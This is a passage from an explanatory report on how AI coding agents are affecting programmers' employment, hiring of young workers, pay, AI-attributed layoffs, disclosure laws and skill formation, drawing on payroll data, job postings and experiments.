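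Programmers therefore use compilers and coding agents differently. After compiling a program, they keep their source code and almost never look at the machine instructions. If something is wrong, they correct the source and compile it again, and the same source gives a program that behaves the same way. With an agent, they usually keep the code it wrote and discard the request. Asking again may produce a different program based on different guesses. So somebody has to be able to read the agent's code, whereas most programmers no longer need to read a compiler's output.

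This difference creates work that compilers didn't. Baquero argues that AI-written code often doesn't quite do what was intended, except on the most ordinary problems, and that only a programmer can notice and correct the mismatch. He worries that people who spend their time writing prompts will never learn enough programming to do this. Skills also tend to disappear before the systems that need them, as companies still running programs in the old language COBOL have found. If Baquero is right, employers may one day be short of people who can check agents' work, even if they need fewer programmers overall.

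But the guessing also lets some customers do without a programmer, which compilers rarely did. The manager of a small firm can ask an agent for the reminder program in a sentence, and a manager who knows the firm's payment terms can check who received a reminder without reading any code. Programmers are more likely to get the work when customers can't easily check the result, as with a payroll system or software that controls a hospital pump.

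## Programmers' jobs, pay and entry into the profession

US employers have kept adding coding jobs since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, but at about a fifth of the earlier pace. The slowdown has affected early-career programmers much more than experienced ones. Economists disagree about how much of the slowdown AI has caused.

### Slower growth in coding jobs

Crane and Soto, who work at the US Federal Reserve, wanted to track workers whose jobs depend heavily on programming, whatever their job title. They used O*NET, a government database that rates how important programming is to occupations on a scale from 1 to 5, and chose a cut-off that leaves out IT managers and mechanical engineers. O*NET has no rating for software developers, but Crane and Soto included them because developers describe their own work as mostly hands-on coding. The resulting ten occupations make up 3.7 per cent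 of US workers, or about 5.8 million people. Software developers are the largest group, and the list also includes some less obvious occupations, such as physicists.

Coders might simply work in industries that have had a bad few years. To allow for this, Crane and Soto calculated how fast coding jobs would have grown if every industry had kept the same proportion of coders. Suppose half of all coders work in banks and half in software firms. If the banks' staff grows by 2 per cent and the software firms' by 4 per cent, the number of coders should grow by 3 per cent. If it grows by less, something has affected coders in particular. The last column of the table shows how much faster coding jobs have fallen behind this expected growth since ChatGPT's release than before.

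| Where coders work | Yearly growth before ChatGPT | Yearly growth since | Extra shortfall against the expected path |
|---|---|---|---|
| All industries | 4.9% | 1.0% | 3.2 points a year |
| Industries where more than a tenth of workers are coders | 6.1% | −0.1% | 3.6 points a year |
| All other industries | 3.9% | 1.9% | 3.0 points a year |

The shortfall is about as large outside the technology industry as inside it, so a slump in that industry can't explain it. Crane and Soto ran the same test on the occupations least exposed to AI and found no consistent change after ChatGPT was released.

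A shortfall of three percentage points a year for three years comes to about 500,000 jobs, or 9 per cent of all coding jobs. Crane and Soto warn against concluding that AI eliminated that many jobs. Many of the people affected will have found other work, perhaps in management jobs that now involve some coding.

The result also has weak points. When Crane and Soto made the group of coders a quarter smaller or larger, about half the estimates lost statistical significance, though nearly all still showed slower growth. A test for the date of the change gave June 2022, five months before ChatGPT came out. They suspect that the test merged the end of the pandemic with the arrival of ChatGPT, because the gap became large only in mid-2024.

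### The gap for workers aged 22 to 25

The survey that Crane and Soto used is too small to follow young programmers separately. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses a much larger set of records from the payroll company ADP. It follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million employees in any month, and sorts occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could affect.

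Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 per cent after November 2022 in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three. The exposed groups therefore have 19 per cent fewer young workers than if they had kept pace with the others (89 rather than 110 for every 100 in 2022). A year earlier the gap was 15 per cent. There is no such gap among older workers. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10 per cent.

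Employers opened this gap by hiring fewer young people, not by dismissing more of them. Young workers in the most exposed occupations have become less likely to leave their jobs since 2022. The losses are concentrated in occupations where people mostly hand whole tasks to AI, while employment is flat or rising where they mostly use it to help with their own work.

These figures cover many occupations besides programming, including customer service. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab tracks software developers separately on a dashboard based on the same payroll records. In October 2026 it showed a large decline at ages 22 to 25, modest declines in the next-youngest groups, and growth in all older groups.

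ADP's clients are larger than the average firm, so their experience may not be typical. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13 per cent in the payroll records but only 2 per cent in a national census survey, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Most of the disagreement comes from education, health and public administration. In professional, information and financial services, which employ a large share of programmers, the two sources nearly match, at 23 and 21 per cent. The payroll figures therefore look more reliable for programmers than the overall comparison suggests.

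### Interest rates, over-hiring and taxes

The Federal Reserve began to raise interest rates in March 2022, which made it more expensive for companies to borrow and grow. SIEPR's *What is really happening to jobs*, a Stanford University policy brief, cites two papers that found hiring in AI-exposed occupations started to fall after rates began to rise but before ChatGPT was released. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the jobs most sensitive to interest rates, such as construction jobs, tend to be the least exposed to AI. Their estimate barely changes when they account for that sensitivity, and the gap kept widening after rates had peaked. But their measure of sensitivity dates from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss how higher rates affected software firms.

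Technology companies also hired heavily during the pandemic and may simply have been correcting for that. This explanation is well supported for the industry as a whole. Employment at software publishers grew by more than 10 per cent a year between February 2020 and October 2022, and has hardly changed since. Crane and Soto found that total employment in the industries with the most coders is close to its pre-pandemic trend.

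Over-hiring is a weaker explanation for the gap between young workers. Relative to the least exposed occupations, employment of young people in the most exposed ones rose by about 13 points early in the pandemic and was back at its old level by November 2022. A simple correction should have stopped there, but employment has since fallen by about another 17 points on the same measure.

A change in US tax law also made developers more expensive in the short run. Companies had been able to deduct research and development costs, which usually include developers' salaries, in the year they spent the money, but from 2022 they had to spread the deduction over several years. Studies disagree on whether companies cut research spending as a result. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap remains when they leave out technology firms and computer occupations. This shows that the tax change can't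 explain why employers hire fewer young customer-service workers, but it doesn't show that the change had no effect on young programmers. Crane and Soto's result is a better answer, because they found nearly the same shortfall of coders in industries that employ few of them, where the tax change should matter less.

Adjusting for education weakens the result most. Exposed occupations employ many more graduates, and allowing for this cuts the estimated gap between the most and least exposed young workers from 18 to 9 per cent. If graduates had a bad few years for reasons unrelated to AI, such as pandemic damage to their education, the smaller figure is closer to AI's effect. But language models are best at the kind of knowledge that universities teach from textbooks, so the adjustment may also remove part of AI's effect.

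The timing suggests that AI had little to do with the losses before 2024. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports that, with the fullest set of controls, the decline in exposed occupations becomes statistically significant only in 2024, when Crane and Soto's gap also widened. Even in that year, coding agents can't have done much of the work. The agent that fixed the pylint bug solved 12.5 per cent of SWE-bench in 2024, and Anthropic did not release Claude Code until February 2025. Chen and Stratton estimate that the AI assistants available before then only slightly increased the amount of code programmers wrote.

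If AI did reduce hiring in 2024, it may have done so mainly by changing employers' expectations. Crane and Soto point out that hiring and dismissing people are both expensive, so a company that expects AI to replace some of its staff soon may stop recruiting before the technology can do the job.

### Job postings and pay since agents arrived

Demand for programmers has partly recovered since agents came into use. Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the jobs website Indeed, reports that US postings for software developers rose by almost 15 per cent between the launch of Claude Code and June 2026, while postings for all jobs fell by 7 per cent. Developer postings had dropped by more than half in 2022 and 2023, and in June 2026 they were still 27.5 per cent below their pre-pandemic level. A similar recovery has begun in most large economies that Indeed follows, but not in Germany or France.

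Postings for other exposed occupations have also recovered faster than the rest over the past year, after falling furthest between 2022 and 2026. This counts against the view that agents are already destroying programming jobs, since demand fell before agents arrived and rose afterwards. But it doesn't prove that agents created the new jobs, because employers may have finished correcting their over-hiring, and not every posting leads to a hire.

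Senior roles account for 71 per cent of the increase in developer postings between May 2025 and May 2026. The other 29 per cent must come from junior and mid-level roles, so employers are advertising more of those too, but the figures don't separate beginners from people with a few years' experience. Jobs with AI in the title account for 37 per cent of the increase, and some of these are also senior roles.

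Pay has changed much less than hiring. Crane and Soto found no break in coders' average wages in 2022. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base pay between occupations more and less exposed to AI, and starting pay for young recruits had no clear link to exposure. Growth in advertised pay for software jobs was "volatile, but trending up" at the end of 2025, according to an earlier report from Indeed Hiring Lab (2026).

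Pay can stay stable even when demand for programmers weakens. If employers hire fewer beginners, who earn the least, average pay rises even if nobody gets a raise. Employers are also slow to cut salaries, and base pay figures leave out bonuses and company shares, which can be a large part of a programmer's income. Still, there is no sign so far of the low wages that followed the first cotton mills.

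Chen and Stratton found no significant change in employment at firms that adopted agents, but this finding is more certain for total staff than for engineers. They can rule out a fall of more than 2.9 per cent in total employment. For engineers, they can rule out only a fall of more than 13.8 per cent, so the result is consistent with a 10 per cent fall in engineering staff.

### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

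Technology companies announced 178,450 job cuts in the first eleven months of 2026, 16 per cent more than in the same months of 2025, according to the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*). Announced cuts across all industries fell by 41 per cent, but more than half of that drop came from government, which had cut very heavily the year before. The technology figure covers all employees, including sales and support staff, and companies may not carry out all the cuts they announce.

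Employers blamed AI for 142,393 of the year's job cuts, or 21 per cent, up from 54,694 in the same period of 2025, according to *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026). The monthly figures vary widely. Employers attributed 20,992 cuts to AI in November, more than sixteen times as many as in October, according to the Chinese financial news site 中财网 (2026). AI's ability to replace people did not grow that much in a month, so the total must depend on a few large announcements. Many of November's cuts came from consumer goods makers and insurers, so they are a poor guide to what is happening to programmers.

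The payments company Block, Snapchat's owner Snap, and Atlassian, which makes the Jira software, have all announced large layoffs this year and cited AI. A company has reason to cite AI even when it isn't the main cause, since investors may be happier to hear that it is becoming more efficient than that it hired too many people. According to the Stanford brief, some of these layoffs seem to come from over-hiring or from a wish to free up cash for AI investments. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has accused companies of "AI-washing" their layoffs, and the investor Marc Andreessen called AI a "silver bullet excuse" for companies that have far too many staff.

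New York requires companies to notify the state before a mass layoff, and in March 2025 it added a box to the form for layoffs caused by "technological innovation or automation". A company that ticks it must name the technology. In the first year or so, however, more than 160 companies filed notices and none ticked the box, according to National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026). They included Amazon, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, which have all talked about adopting AI tools, according to HR Grapevine's *WARN filings* (2026).

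The empty boxes are weak evidence that AI played no part. New York added the question without changing the law, so companies may think answering is optional. The form also doesn't make clear whether AI has to be the only cause or one of several. Companies have reason to exaggerate AI's role to investors and to play it down on a government form, so neither source gives a reliable count. California may soon have a better count. A law signed in September 2026 requires employers to disclose more when AI or other automation causes a mass layoff, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*.

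Even perfect layoff figures would miss most of what Brynjolfsson and colleagues found, because a company that decides not to replace junior developers who leave makes no announcement and files no notice. One of the bills before New York's legislature this year would require companies that are listed on a stock exchange or have more than a hundred employees to report positions they left unfilled because of AI. In August, a state senator, a member of the state Assembly and labour leaders urged the governor to sign a bill that would make private employers report how AI affects the workforce (New York State Senate, *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act*, 2026).

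### How a profession can shrink without layoffs

On one reading of these figures, experienced engineers are doing well because agents let them apply their judgement to more work, while beginners can't get in because agents now do the small, easily checked tasks that companies used to give them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces what people learn from textbooks more readily than what they learn on the job. In their data, employment of experienced workers grew faster in occupations that rely on practice and mentoring, while employment of young workers grew more slowly in those that rely on formal knowledge. They describe this evidence as only suggestive.

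If this continued, programming could become the small expert trade that Welsh predicted without layoffs. Suppose there are 100 programmers, spread evenly by age, whose careers last 40 years, so 2.5 retire each year and 2.5 beginners replace them. If employers hire half as many beginners, 75 programmers are left after twenty years and 50 after forty. If they hire no beginners, 50 are left after twenty years. In both cases, the average age of programmers rises over those first twenty years.

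By the same calculation, it would take 36 years to reduce the number of programmers by the 90 per cent that Amodei expects, even with no new hires. Many programmers move into management or other work long before they retire, and if careers lasted 20 years, the same fall would take 18 years. A fall that large within a decade would also need mass layoffs.

The split might not go that far, because as experienced programmers became scarce, their pay would rise and employers would have more reason to train new ones. But each company would rather hire someone a competitor had trained. The simple tasks that beginners did used to cover part of the cost of training them. If an agent does those tasks for a few dollars, the company has to bear the whole cost and may then see the programmer leave.

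AI tools could also make beginners more attractive to employers. In one experiment that the Stanford brief describes, programmers with GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant, finished a task 56 per cent faster, and the less experienced ones gained most. That helps a beginner if the company still needs a person to do the task, but not if a senior engineer can give it straight to an agent.

It is also uncertain whether AI caused the split. Employers in most industries are hiring and dismissing fewer people than before, which hurts anyone who doesn't yet have a job. Remote work makes it harder to learn from colleagues and may have discouraged companies from hiring juniors. Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler found that remote work accounted for much of the apparent link between AI exposure and weak hiring of juniors. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the analysis as closely as they could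 on payroll records and still found a link with AI, so the result seems to depend on the data used. Some junior jobs may also have moved to small new firms that ADP doesn't cover well, although early research suggests that start-ups built around AI hire mostly senior people.

The unemployment rate among recent graduates of all subjects reached 5.6 per cent in early 2026, up 1.6 points in three years. That is weak evidence about programming in particular. Across the whole workforce, unemployment has risen slightly less in the occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed.

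### Learning to program with AI

Beginners who do find a job may learn less from it. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a randomised experiment on how programmers learn an unfamiliar tool. As InfoQ (2026) reports, they recruited 52 mostly junior engineers who had used Python every week for at least a year. None of them knew Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. All the engineers completed two coding tasks with Trio, half of the group with an AI assistant, and then took a quiz on debugging, reading code and the library's concepts.

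The group with AI scored 50 per cent on average, and the group without it scored 67. The biggest difference was on debugging, the skill people most need when they check an agent's work. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, which could easily be chance. The group without AI ran into many more errors while they worked, which seems to have taught them how the library behaves, according to The Decoder. Within the AI group, people who asked the assistant to explain things learned more than those who had it write the code.

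Shen and Tamkin ran the experiment at Anthropic, which had no commercial reason to want this result. But the experiment was small and covered one library, and the quiz came right after the tasks, so it can't show whether someone who works with agents for two years ends up a worse programmer or just knows different things. The trial of 54 students building a website had a similar result, with more output and less understanding.

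*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming contest website, from 2018 to 2025 and looked for signs of AI use in their practice records. Users with stronger signs of AI use improved more slowly, except those who had reached the elite international contests for students. Weak programmers may rely on AI more, so slower progress could be a cause of AI use as much as a result. The pattern among elite contestants suggests that AI harms people less when they use it to practise than when they use it to avoid practising.

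This makes hiring harder, because two applicants can submit equally good work made with AI when only one of them understands it. Contests that forbid AI can reveal the difference, and a company could do the same with a test or an interview. One newcomer interviewed for *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) had submitted mostly AI-written code in the first month of a job and couldn't explain why it was structured that way. The problem came to light only because someone asked during code review.

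Junior developers are also asking their colleagues different questions. In 12 of the 13 accounts in *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), an interview study, they no longer asked seniors how to write something or which library to use, because they got those answers from AI. They still asked about the project's conventions, business rules and the system's design. This could be an improvement, since Naur thought programmers had to learn these things from other people. But most interviewees also said they learned less deeply with AI than by reading and by trial and error. Some had made their own rules to prevent this, such as never using a function until they understood why it was there.

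Some teams have found ways to keep people familiar with code they didn't write. Two participants in *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* had typed almost none of their code, but their team gave its agents written instructions to follow a structure that everyone already knew. They navigated the code as fast as people who had written everything by hand. Another participant did the same after reading the name of every function the agent produced.

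Training laws may not reach the people who most need them. A second New York bill would require employers with at least 50 staff to give workers displaced by automation either 90 days of continued pay or a place on a retraining programme. It would help a programmer who loses a job to an agent, but not a graduate the company never hired.
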